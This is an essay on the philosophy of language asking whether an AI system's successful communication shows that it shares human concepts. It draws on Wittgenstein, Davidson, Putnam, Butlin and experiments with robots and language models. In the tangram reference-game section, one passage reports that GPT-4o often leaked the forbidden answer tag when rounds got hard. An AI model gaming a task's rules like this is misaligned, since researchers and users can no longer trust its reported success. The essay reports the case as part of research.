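# Whether successful communication shows that an AI system shares human concepts

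## The question and the terms it needs

People and AI systems use the same words with each other every day, and the systems usually do what people want when they make a request. Philosophers of language and mind ask whether this success shows that a system means by a word what people mean by it. The question was first asked about pairs of people, and researchers have since begun to study it in machines by experiment.

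Suppose a household robot's owner says "bring me the cup" every day for a year, sometimes in the kitchen and sometimes in the garden. The robot always brings the cup, never a bowl. Does the robot mean by "cup" what people mean by it?

The perfect record is an idealisation. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a humanoid robot from the company Figure that made beds, folded towels and tidied living rooms in houses it had not been in before. Figure reported a 56% success rate on whole tasks. A perfect record is still the hard case to consider, because the question is easy to answer when a robot often fetches the wrong thing.

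### Concept, content and conception

A concept is the internal representation that a person or a system uses to think about a kind, a property or a thing. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition for having concepts: a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If a robot can register a dirty cup and a broken plate but could never register a broken cup, it has an internal state that responds to cups, but that state is not a concept.

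The content of a concept is what it refers to or is true of. The owner's concept of a cup is true of the cup on her desk and of cups in museums she will never visit. Two concepts have the same content exactly when they refer to the same things.

A conception is the set of beliefs, examples and associations that someone attaches to a concept. The owner's conception of a cup includes a chipped blue one and the feel of hot china. The robot's might consist of camera images, grip widths and a value for the force that snaps a handle. Conceptions differ between any two people and change from week to week, while the concept's content stays the same. A potter and the owner are both thinking about cups, even though the potter knows far more about them.

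Philosophers also use the term "cognitive significance" to distinguish concepts that have the same content when the thinker can't tell that they do. An early astronomer might have had one concept for the evening star and another for the morning star, and needed years of observation to discover that both were concepts of Venus. A robot could be in a similar position if it had one representation tied to the spoken word "cup" and another tied to the object it had learned to grip, with nothing linking the two.

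The question about the robot is primarily about content. Its strange conception of cups settles very little, since the potter's may be strange too. People disagree about how much a conception can vary before the content changes too, and about what evidence would show that the content had changed.

### Three grades of success

"The communication succeeded" can mean several things. What Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, calls the received view requires the hearer to grasp the same content that the speaker expressed. Everyday standards are looser, and they can conflict. In an example from the philosopher Peter Pagin, which Valente discusses in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, Anna asks Bob to the movies, and Bob points at Claire and answers that he has to go to her bank. Anna gathers that Bob is busy. She would gather the same if she thought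 he meant a riverbank or was pointing at someone else, even though she would then have misunderstood what he said.

For the robot it helps to separate three grades: right outcome, right referent and right understanding.

An exchange has the right outcome when the speaker gets what she wanted, such as when a robot brings the cup she asked for. Hernández-Conde's *An expectation-based view of human communication* defines success in roughly this way, by the speaker's expectations and the hearer's public response, without requiring shared meanings or intentions.

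A robot told to bring the cup can succeed without having picked out the cup. Suppose it treats "the cup" as a name for the tray, and the cup stands on the tray every morning. The robot brings the tray, and the owner drinks her coffee. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements, provide a real example. *LangForce* (2026) reports training such a model with the instructions masked, leaving only the images. Across 24 simulated tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. The training and test scenes were so alike that a model could infer the task from the images. The second model's success rate is therefore very weak evidence that it used its instructions, though this doesn't prove that it ignored them.

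Finding out requires breaking the link between the words and the scene. The experiments in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this by recombining positions and colours. One model, Being-H0.5, succeeded on "top" 100% of the time, and on "red" 95% of the time when the red object was the upper one. It failed on "bottom" and "blue", and often grasped the upper object whatever the instruction. If the red object had always been on top, the model would have seemed to know what "red" meant.

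The next grade, right referent, requires the hearer to single out the thing the speaker was talking about. The tray robot fails at this grade. A story that the philosopher Brian Loar told in 1976 is usually taken to show that this grade is still not enough for understanding. Smith and Jones have been chatting about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is being interviewed on television, but neither of them realises it is him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train, so he forms a belief about the right person but misunderstands the remark.

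The robot can do what Jones did. Suppose it takes "the cup" to mean whatever the owner last touched, and she last touched the cup. The robot then singles out the right object and brings it. If she had last touched a newspaper instead, it would have gone to get the newspaper.

Loar's own explanation of Jones's failure was that the speaker and the hearer must think of the referent in the same way. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* argues that this requirement is too strong. When Paula tells Charlotte "You are tall", Paula thinks of Charlotte as the person she is addressing, while Charlotte thinks of herself as "I", yet they communicate successfully. The paper instead attributes Jones's failure to luck, because he picked out the right man without knowing that he had. Valente sides with a third diagnosis, from the philosopher Ray Buchanan, that the hearer must arrive at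 the thought by recognising what the speaker intended. In Buchanan's example, a man who may not speak on a religious holiday draws a mountain to ask for a film with "Mountain" in its title. His friend mistakes the drawing for a cowboy hat but still infers correctly which film he wants to see, because it is a cowboy movie.

All three diagnoses lead to the same conclusion about Jones and about the robot with its last-touched rule, so we don't need to choose between them here. Right understanding means that the hearer identifies the referent by taking the words as the speaker meant them, not by luck.

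Meeting a higher grade doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones, since a robot can understand the request perfectly and still drop the cup on the stairs. Right understanding also concerns only one exchange, whereas content covers every cup. A robot could understand this morning's request exactly as intended and still have a concept of a cup that leaves out espresso cups.

Which grade matters depends on what the speaker wants. *Context and communicative success* (2020) makes this point against theories with one fixed standard. A thirsty owner needs only the outcome, but someone deciding whether to send the robot into a house full of unfamiliar crockery needs to know more.

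### The reference game

Much of the experimental evidence comes from reference games, in which a speaker describes one item among several and a listener must pick it out. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (2025) uses a very simple version, with data from 948 games between people. Both players see the same three colour patches, but in different orders, so descriptions like "the left one" don't help. Only the speaker knows which patch is the target. The speaker types a description, and the listener may ask for clarification before choosing. People chose correctly 90.0% of the time overall, 97.0% when the colours were far apart and 83.3% when they were close. The game's difficulty and what it tests depend largely on the items other than the target.

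A richer version uses tangrams, silhouettes made of simple geometric pieces, which have no standard names. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, describe the rules that human pairs followed in one collection of recorded games:

1. Both players see the same board of 20 shapes. On the speaker's screen, a box marks the target.
2. The speaker describes the target, for instance by what it resembles.
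3. The listener can ask questions, and then selects a shape.
4. If the choice is right, the pair gains a point, that shape moves to a new place, and the players swap roles.
5. If it is wrong, the pair loses two points and the round continues until the listener finds the target.

Each shape appears about four times in a session, and human pairs shorten their descriptions as it recurs. They describe an orange shape that looks like a dinosaur at length the first time, then later just call it "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such a label a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners that need not hold for anyone else.

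AI players can't click on a screen, so Wang and colleagues gave every shape a two-letter tag for the listener to name, and forbade the speaker to write it. In pilot runs, OpenAI's model GPT-4o often gave away the tag when a round got difficult, which let the listener answer correctly without a description of the shape, so the researchers chose a different model.

With *n* items on the board, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*n*. For 12 tangrams, this is 8.33%. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) gives this figure and reports that people are 78% accurate the first time round. The probability of three correct blind guesses in a row is 1 in 1,728, so a long run of successes practically rules out guessing.

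A listener can pick the right item every time and still have the wrong interpretation. If a table holds a white cup, a fork and a green book, a listener who thinks "cup" means "white thing" will choose correctly in every round of this kind. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) takes its title from exchanges like this, in which the parties coordinate while interpreting the signal differently. If the table instead holds a brown cup and a white plate, the two meanings pick out different items. A case that separates two candidate meanings in this way is a discriminating test.

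### Whose meaning

"What people mean by 'cup'" also needs a definition. It could refer to how most speakers apply the word, to how experts use it, or to a community-wide convention that individual speakers, even many of them at once, can get wrong.

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, sort words by what speakers treat as the authority on their meaning. In their first example, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. When he hears that arthritis affects only joints, he takes the claim back, because he had wanted to use the word as doctors do. Using a word with the meaning that others give it is called deference. The authority on "game" is the practice of the whole community, since there is no expert definition. The authority on "water" is the substance itself,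 and scientists stand in for it because they are best placed to find out what it is. In all these cases, the meaning of a speaker's word depends partly on something outside the speaker, which is the thesis of semantic externalism.

"Cup" seems much more like "game" than like "arthritis". A potter may distinguish carefully between cups and mugs, but few people would withdraw a request for a cup after learning of the distinction. It is doubtful whether experts fix the meaning even of medical words. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, point out that a leading authority on arthritis might speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how that person could fix the meaning of an English word. They think speakers can share a meaning without deferring to anyone.

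That leaves majority application and convention, which differ in whether most people can be mistaken about what a word applies to. Suppose most people who see a certain small bowl in poor light call it a cup. If majority application settles the matter, the bowl is a cup, but if convention does, those people could be wrong.

Either way, one has to say which people count, and *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation* (Lassiter, 2008) shows why that is difficult. From Assam to Afghanistan, the speech of each village differs slightly from that of the next. Neighbours understand each other all the way along, yet the region contains many forms of speech whose speakers cannot understand one another, so no natural border marks off "the community". The same difficulty arises with the robot in the kitchen. If the owner calls her thermos flask a cup and the robot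 has learned to do the same, it uses the word as she does but not as most people on her street do.

### Four answers

We can ask whether the robot shares a human concept without deciding whether it is conscious, because a concept's content is a matter of what the concept is true of. The two questions are connected for words like "pain", though not for words like "cup", because some philosophers hold that certain concepts are available only to those who have had the relevant experience.

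There are four competing views on whether a robot that never fails to communicate shares human concepts. The simplest is that successful communication is enough, so a robot that handles "cup" correctly in every exchange means what people mean by it. Others hold that membership in a language community fixes the meaning, so a robot that takes the word over from human speakers can mean cup by it even while it makes mistakes about cups. A third view is that nobody can tell without examining the robot's internal structure, the patterns of activation and computation that carry its representations. Finally, some philosophers require only that the robot's concept be similar to the human one or compatible with it, rather than identical. According to *When Does Communication Succeed?*, concepts vary a good deal even among speakers of one language.

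## The view that successful communication is enough

Some philosophers think that once a robot uses "cup" successfully in every exchange, there is nothing more to find out about whether it means cup. On their view, meaning cup consists in using the word this way, so successful use is not just evidence of something hidden.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave this idea its best-known form. Near the start of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a language of four words. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. If the assistant always brings a slab when the builder calls for one, it is hard to say what more he would need to mean slab by "slab". Wittgenstein wrote that for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

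Wittgenstein also gave a reason not to look inside a speaker for the meaning of a word. Suppose everyone owns a box with something in it, calls that thing a "beetle", and can look only into their own box. The boxes could hold different things, or nothing at all, and people could still use the word with each other. The contents would then have no bearing on what "beetle" means in their language. Wittgenstein was discussing words for sensations, but one could argue the same about whatever goes on inside a robot when it hears "cup".

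Using a word involves much more than fetching an object. Someone who can use the word "cup" can also ask which cup, object when a guest calls a bowl a cup, and explain the word to a child. According to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), "use" in the slogan "meaning is use" refers to people conveying their intentions to other people in the real world, not to the pattern in which a word occurs in text.

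### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson asked how anyone could work out what a speaker means from what the speaker does. His thought experiment, radical interpretation, is about interpreting someone "without knowing anything about her/his language", as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas put it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter can observe only the speaker's behaviour and the surroundings. She proceeds roughly like this:

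1. She notes which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. In Davidson's example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him.
2. She runs into a circle. To know what Kurt's sentence means she would have to know what he believes, and to know what he believes she would have to know what his sentences mean.
3. She breaks the circle by assuming that Kurt is mostly right about things in plain view and that his beliefs mostly fit together. Davidson called this the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* labels its two halves correspondence and coherence.
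4. After many observations she conjectures that "Es regnet", said by Kurt, is true exactly when it is raining near him.
5. She divides his sentences into words and gives each word a fixed contribution, so that a finite list of words and rules yields a truth condition for every sentence he could utter.
6. She tests the theory on new sentences. When Kurt seems to say something false, she decides whether it is more plausible that he made a mistake or that she has misread a word.

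Dividing sentences into words makes the test much stricter. "Cup" occurs in requests, complaints, recipes and jokes, and an interpreter who gets its meaning wrong in one sentence will usually have difficulty with others. Davidson thought that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn. He adapted the scenario from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who concluded from it that no translation is uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation can fit a speaker equally well, but he didn't think this made the speaker's words meaningless.

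### Signals and conventions

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how a signal could get a meaning. One party knows something and sends a signal, the other acts on the signal, and both want the action to fit the facts. In his example, a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere warns the countryside accordingly.

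Suppose the robot's owner sometimes wants a cup, sometimes a plate and sometimes a fork, and she has three sounds to choose from. She can assign sounds to wants in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, including those that use a sound more than once. The robot can assign objects to sounds in 27 ways. Of the 729 combinations, only 6 get her the right object every time. Lewis called these signalling systems. In some of them the sound "cup" goes with cups and in others with forks, and nothing about the sound itself favours any of the six.

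In Lewis's definition, a signalling system becomes a convention when the people involved conform to it, expect each other to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. On this account, "cup" means cup because of such a convention. Lewis later extended the account from single signals to whole languages, where the convention is to be truthful in the language and to trust others to be truthful.

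It isn't obvious that a robot can be party to such a convention. Its behaviour can conform to one, but Lewis also required expectations and preferences. Brian Skyrms and others later showed that simple trial-and-error learners can settle on a signalling system without either, so one could drop that requirement and keep the rest of Lewis's account. But each requirement dropped makes a signalling system less like what people have when they share a word.

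Davidson didn't think communication needed conventions. Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop speaks of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and her listeners understand her. If Davidson is right, a successful exchange shows that the speaker and hearer understand each other at that moment, but not that either of them uses their words as the community does. An owner and her robot could therefore understand each other perfectly in a private dialect.

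### The parity argument

The case for applying all this to machines often starts from a comparison with other people:

1. The only evidence anyone has that other people share her concepts is that she communicates successfully with them.
2. That evidence is good enough for her to know that they do.
3. A robot could communicate with her just as successfully, for just as long and on just as many topics.
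4. The same evidence supports the same conclusion in both cases, unless she knows of a relevant difference between the robot and a person.
5. She knows of no such difference.
6. So she could know that the robot shares her concepts.

Davidson's work supports the starting point. He held that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). When an old friend says that the sea is calm today, we take her to mean that the sea is calm. In doing so we assume that she speaks the same English as we do, and we can tell that only by interpreting her.

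Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, draws a similar comparison: nobody had to understand how brains work to know that people communicate, so perhaps nobody has to understand a neural network to know that an AI does. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. They argue that people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and that the same everyday practice leads people to say that language models answer questions. Since only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, they think we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to language models too.

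The premise that success is our only evidence that other people share our concepts is too strong. We also know that they have bodies and senses like ours and learned to talk as children, among people and objects such as cups. A neighbour's correct use of "cup" therefore only confirms what we already had good reason to expect, whereas a robot's correct use is nearly all the evidence we have about it. This doesn't refute the parity argument, but it means a robot needs a longer and more varied record of success than a neighbour does.

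Language models also differ from people in having learned from an enormous collection of human writing. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions or similar ones, or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. They therefore treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

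The chatbot ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, shows how that can happen. Many users felt that it understood them, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. When a user typed "mother", the program replied with a stock sentence such as "Tell me more about your family", and when it found no keyword, it returned to something the user had said earlier. Anyone who read its roughly 200 lines of code could see that it understood nothing. Bonard concludes that casual impressions can mislead, because people attribute minds to machines too readily and may also refuse to do so out of prejudice. He recommends listing the mental abilities that are sufficient for human communication and testing machines for them with controlled experiments, as psychologists do with people.

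Successful communication may not show that *people* mean the same thing either. Bertrand Russell claimed that they never do. Someone who has walked down Piccadilly, he argued, attaches a different meaning to the name than someone who has only heard that it is an important street in London. Rapaport (2003) quotes this in *What Did You Mean by That?* and agrees. He describes a paradox of communication, in which we almost always fail to convey exactly what we mean but almost always nearly succeed, because we ignore small misunderstandings and resolve larger ones by talking. Russell's example is less damaging than it seems, since both people are thinking about the same street and differ only in their conceptions of it. But if Rapaport is right, success shows only that people closely agree in what they mean, and it can't show more than that for a robot.

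### The explanatory argument

The other main argument doesn't rely on a comparison with people. It treats shared meaning as a hypothesis and asks how well it explains the record:

1. A robot and the people around it have communicated successfully for a long time, on many topics and in unfamiliar situations.
2. If they mean the same by their words, this is what we should expect.
3. No other hypothesis explains the record as well.
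4. So they probably mean the same.

The strength of this argument depends on what else could explain successful communication. Chance is easy to dismiss, and so is pure memorisation, at least for language models. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner reply that language models aren't like this, since their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

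Subtler shortcuts are harder to rule out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the code was equally simple in both cases. Newer reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as text.

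Repeated success can also fail to distinguish between rival meanings. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that the robot means cup by "cup" and that it means white thing. If the cup is the only white thing in the kitchen, both hypotheses predict success, so after 365 successes the odds are still even. She then puts a brown cup next to a white plate and asks for the cup. Suppose a robot that means cup would bring the cup 95% of the time, and one that means white thing would bring it 5% of the time. If the robot brings the cup, the odds are 19 to 1 that it means cup. If it brings the cup in three such tests with independent errors, the odds are 6,859 to 1.

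The variety of successful exchanges matters far more than their number, so the argument depends mostly on the condition that communication succeeds "on many topics and in unfamiliar situations". Philosophers dispute whether variety could ever be enough, since Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke each argued that some rival meanings would fit all the evidence about use.

### Evidence or definition

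"Success is enough" can mean two things. It might mean that successful communication is very good evidence of shared meaning, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, or that sharing a meaning is nothing more than communicating successfully. Wittgenstein and Davidson are closer to the second claim, although both had more in mind than getting the right result. In *What is Communicative Success?*, Pagin (2008) observes that such philosophers discussed successful communication mostly as a step towards claims about meaning and said little about what success consists in.

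The parity and explanatory arguments support only the claim that successful communication is evidence of shared meaning. The explanatory argument conflicts with the bolder claim that sharing a meaning just is communicating successfully. If that claim were true, shared meaning couldn't explain why communication succeeds, just as being a bachelor doesn't explain why someone is unmarried.

The meaning of "success" is also a problem for the bolder claim. Hernández-Conde's definition refers only to the outcome, so by design an exchange can succeed without the parties understanding each other, and it is hard to see how shared meaning could consist in that. The claim is much more plausible if success requires the hearer to take the words as the speaker meant them. But then it doesn't help with the robot, because we would have to know that the robot understood the word before we could say that the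 exchange had succeeded.

### Loar's stockbroker

Brian Loar's story of the stockbroker challenges both claims. Jones misunderstood Smith's remark but identified the right man by luck, so anyone who judged the exchange by its outcome or by its referent would count it as a success.

One reply is that Smith and Jones would discover the misunderstanding if they kept talking. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* imagines a continuation in which Jones asks whether Smith worked out the man's job from what the man reads on the train. Smith answers that he meant the man in the interview and has no idea what the man on the train does for a living. Since one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding, the case seems to count only against people who would judge communication by a single exchange.

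But if the telephone rings after Smith's first remark and they never return to the subject, Jones has still misunderstood, even though no failure ever occurs. Someone who thinks that shared meaning consists in success must therefore count the conversations Smith and Jones would have had as well as the ones they did have. The case is less of a problem for the weaker claim that success is evidence of shared meaning, because evidence can be incomplete. A record of actual conversations is only a sample of what would happen, and a short record can mislead.

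The paper also proposes that the possible situations that matter are those in which the hearer's false beliefs about who is who are true. The test is whether he would still have identified the right person. Jones believes that the man on television and the man on the train are two different people. If they were, he would have picked the wrong one, so he was right only because his belief is false.

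In another case, a hotel guest gets a text message warning him that he is in danger. The sender has seen him on a security video. The guest had glanced at the same blurred video and mistaken the man in it for someone else, but he takes the warning to be about himself and leaves. The message would still have been addressed to him if the man in the video had been someone else, so his mistake made no difference and he understood the warning.

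### The octopus

Bender and Koller describe a case in which conversation goes well for longer. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

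The octopus manages small talk, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks how it worked for B. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and couldn't build the device, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful help.

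Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. Because intentions are about things outside language and the octopus has only ever had the expressions, they argue that it could not have learned the relation, however long it listened. When A found its replies sensible, she was supplying the meaning herself, because people who write English usually mean something by it and she assumed the writer of the replies did too.

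The octopus case shows that sustained success at small talk is poor evidence of shared concepts. It is less of a problem for someone who requires success across many topics, because the octopus fails that test. Bender and Koller say that any system that learned only from linguistic form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If so, a system that passed must have learned from more than form, which is close to what the explanatory argument needs.

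Their prediction has held up poorly for conversation. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could answer that these models fall outside their argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Today's chatbots also train on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a model might learn some meaning from reading-comprehension exercises that specify how texts relate to each other, or from code paired with sample inputs and outputs.

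A remark about translation makes their position harder to test. They say it would seem to contradict them if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If every success can be reclassified as not requiring understanding, no success could count against the argument, so the tests that do require it have to be chosen in advance.

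Van Duijn and colleagues list three replies to the octopus argument. Two of them are that a system could inherit reference from the community whose texts it learned from, and that researchers should settle the matter by examining the system's internal representations. Both lead away from the success view. The other reply is that meaning may not require contact with the world. People understand "justice" and "prime number" without perceiving either, and what they understand may largely be how these concepts relate to others, which a system could learn from text. Millière and Buckner doubt that this is enough. Block's version of the theory defined a concept's role partly by its links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks, and it is unclear whether statistical relations between words amount to the inferential relations the theory requires. Specialists were also divided in a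 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Systems that see and act

Davidson himself doubted that a machine confined to text could mean anything. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine thinks if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Davidson objected that a thinking machine must mean something by its answers, and that the judge can't establish this from the messages alone. In his view, an interpreter has to see what causes the speaker's responses. Kurt's interpreter, for example, could make sense of "Es regnet" only because she could see the rain. The speaker also needs a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects.

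Davidson objected that Turing's judge sees too little of what happens outside the machine, not that the judge can't look inside it. So Davidson, one of the main sources of the success view, sets a condition that a text-only chatbot fails even if its conversation is flawless. The condition is open to challenge, since it may hold for "cup" and "rain" but not for "prime number".

A household robot can meet this condition, because it and its owner both see the cup, respond to it, and can observe each other responding. The case is less clear for software agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete", and van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and has a lasting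 effect on it only if developers use the episode for further training. They know of no study that has tested whether acting in the world changes how such a system represents the words it uses.

Cameras and arms may also matter less than they seem to. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that cameras and arms are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On this account, what matters is whether training selected the system's internal states for getting things in the world right. Training on people's preferences for accurate answers could do that for a model that handles only text. The robots that performed nearly as well with their instructions masked illustrate why having cameras and being able to act is not sufficient, since their success gave little reason to think that they had connected the words to what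 they saw.

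## The view that membership in a language community fixes meaning

People use many words for things they have never seen and couldn't recognise. Someone who has never been near a beech tree can ask whether beeches grow in Scotland, and her question is about beeches. Semantic externalists say this is because she is connected to other speakers and, through them, to the trees. Some think similar connections could let an AI system share human concepts, even if it has no camera and makes many mistakes.

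### Water, elms and arthritis

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. The people there speak something that sounds exactly like English, and they call this liquid "water". If nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth believe the same things about what they call "water" and use the word in the same situations. Putnam argued that her word nevertheless refers to H2O and her double's word to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each community has used the word for.

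Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the word "water" kept its meaning when scientists discovered what water was. This is their reply to the objection that the word's meaning changed when people learned water's composition.

In Putnam's other example, he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But if he had pointed at an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have said something false, so his word "beech" still referred to beeches. His explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts on trees.

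Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts with the example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge imagined the same patient growing up, with the same body and the same experiences, among people who used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. The patient's remark to his doctor might then have been true, and the belief behind it would not have been about arthritis, although only his community would have been different. Burge gave a similar example of someone who believes that sofas are religious artefacts, so he didn't mean the argument to apply only to technical words.

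Saul Kripke gave a related account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" can use it to refer to the physicist Richard Feynman, even if he has forgotten where he heard it and couldn't tell Feynman from any other physicist. Kripke added that the person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't have that intention, so he isn't referring to the emperor.

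### What follows for success

If externalists are right, a robot could share the human concept of a cup and still be bad at fetching cups. Suppose it always leaves the espresso cups in the cupboard. If it got the word "cup" from people who count espresso cups as cups, and would accept their correction, its concept includes espresso cups and it has made a mistake. A robot without that connection to those people could behave the same way because its concept excludes espresso cups.

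A speaker can also apply a word well without sharing the concept. Imagine that a traveller from Twin Earth arrives before anyone knows any chemistry and asks for water. Her hosts bring her H2O, she drinks it happily, and this goes on for weeks. Her word still refers to XYZ, at least until she has lived on Earth long enough for its reference to change. A brown cup next to a white plate would expose a robot that takes "cup" to mean "white thing", but no such test would work on the traveller, because she and her hosts would call a glass of either liquid "water". Examining her brain wouldn't reveal the difference either, so the case is as much a problem for people who want to look inside a system as for people who rely on its success.

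Successful communication is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a concept, but it can be evidence that a concept is shared, because people who apply a word as others do have usually learned it from them. The evidence is better for "cup" than for "water", because cups have no hidden composition that could differ without anyone noticing. If another community means something else by "cup", there should be some object that its members call a cup and we don't, or the reverse.

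Someone who misapplies a word badly enough may not share the concept. Putnam required a competent speaker to know a few stock facts, such as that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model should easily meet a requirement of this kind, since it is best at learning connections between words.

### Butlin's argument

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied externalism in 2021 to systems that deal with the world only through text. He concluded that some chatbots could share human concepts but that a pure language model could not. His argument goes roughly as follows:

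1. An internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it.
2. Which functions a system's states have depends on what the whole system is for, because the states are there to help it do its job.
3. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text. For that job it needs information about words, so it can represent the word "skin" but not skin.
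4. A medical chatbot that advises people whether to see a doctor has a different job. To do it well, the chatbot has to keep track of the user's symptoms, so it would have states that represent skin and rashes.
5. It could also recombine these representations. It would have to be able to register a swollen ankle, a swollen abdomen and a red ankle, which is the kind of flexibility that Gareth Evans required of concepts.
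6. It takes its words from people and adjusts to how they use them, so its concepts get the same content as theirs.

GPT-3 seems to know a good deal about the world, which is a problem for the third step. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test without seeing any worked examples. Butlin replies that a system can often produce true sentences just by producing likely ones. If GPT-3 names Richard I as the king before John, it may only have registered that sentences to that effect are common.

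Butlin also thinks that people's ability to use GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world, such as diagnosis, does not determine what it represents. What an artefact represents depends on the purpose that shaped it, and nobody shaped GPT-3 to diagnose illnesses. Similarly, using a dictionary as a doorstop doesn't change what it was made for.

The last step must address the fact that a chatbot has never had a headache. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis despite knowing too little about it, and Butlin argues that the chatbot's lack of experience is another kind of incomplete understanding. This kind is unusual because the chatbot might know everything in the textbooks about the causes and treatment of headaches. It could also detect users' headaches from what they tell it, much as a doctor does.

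Butlin also doubts that the concepts of pain and red are available only to those who have had the experience. He appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, an expert on colour who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can surely understand the sentence "Rashes are typically red". Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, understood English well enough to earn a degree and write books. Even if people who see colours have an additional concept of red, the concept Mary and Keller had was enough to understand the word.

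These examples show less than Butlin needs. Keller could feel pain, heat and touch, and Mary could see shades of grey, whereas the chatbot has no sensations at all. The examples make it plausible that understanding a word doesn't require any particular sense, but not that something with no senses could understand it. Butlin grants that a chatbot's conception may differ from ours more than Keller's did, but replies that differences in conception don't generally prevent understanding.

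### How today's systems fit

Butlin's division was fairly clear when GPT-3 was new, but it is much less clear now because developers rarely release a language model for general use that was trained only to predict text. They also train it on instructions, people's ratings and often tasks such as writing programs that have to run. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about ratings, this later training might give the model a function that concerns the world.

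Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that later training could determine whether a model's words mean anything. GPT-3 already outperformed earlier models that had received such training, and Grindrod thinks it would be odd for a relatively marginal procedure to make that difference. It was reasonable to call the procedure marginal in GPT-3's day, but it is hard to do so now that developers put far more of their effort into the later stages of training.

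*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) takes a view between these two. It argues that a model trained only on prediction represents which words occur together, and that later training redirects it towards what people believe. This differs from representing the world when people are wrong. If every rater thinks that going out with wet hair causes colds, the training rewards the model for agreeing, whether or not they are right.

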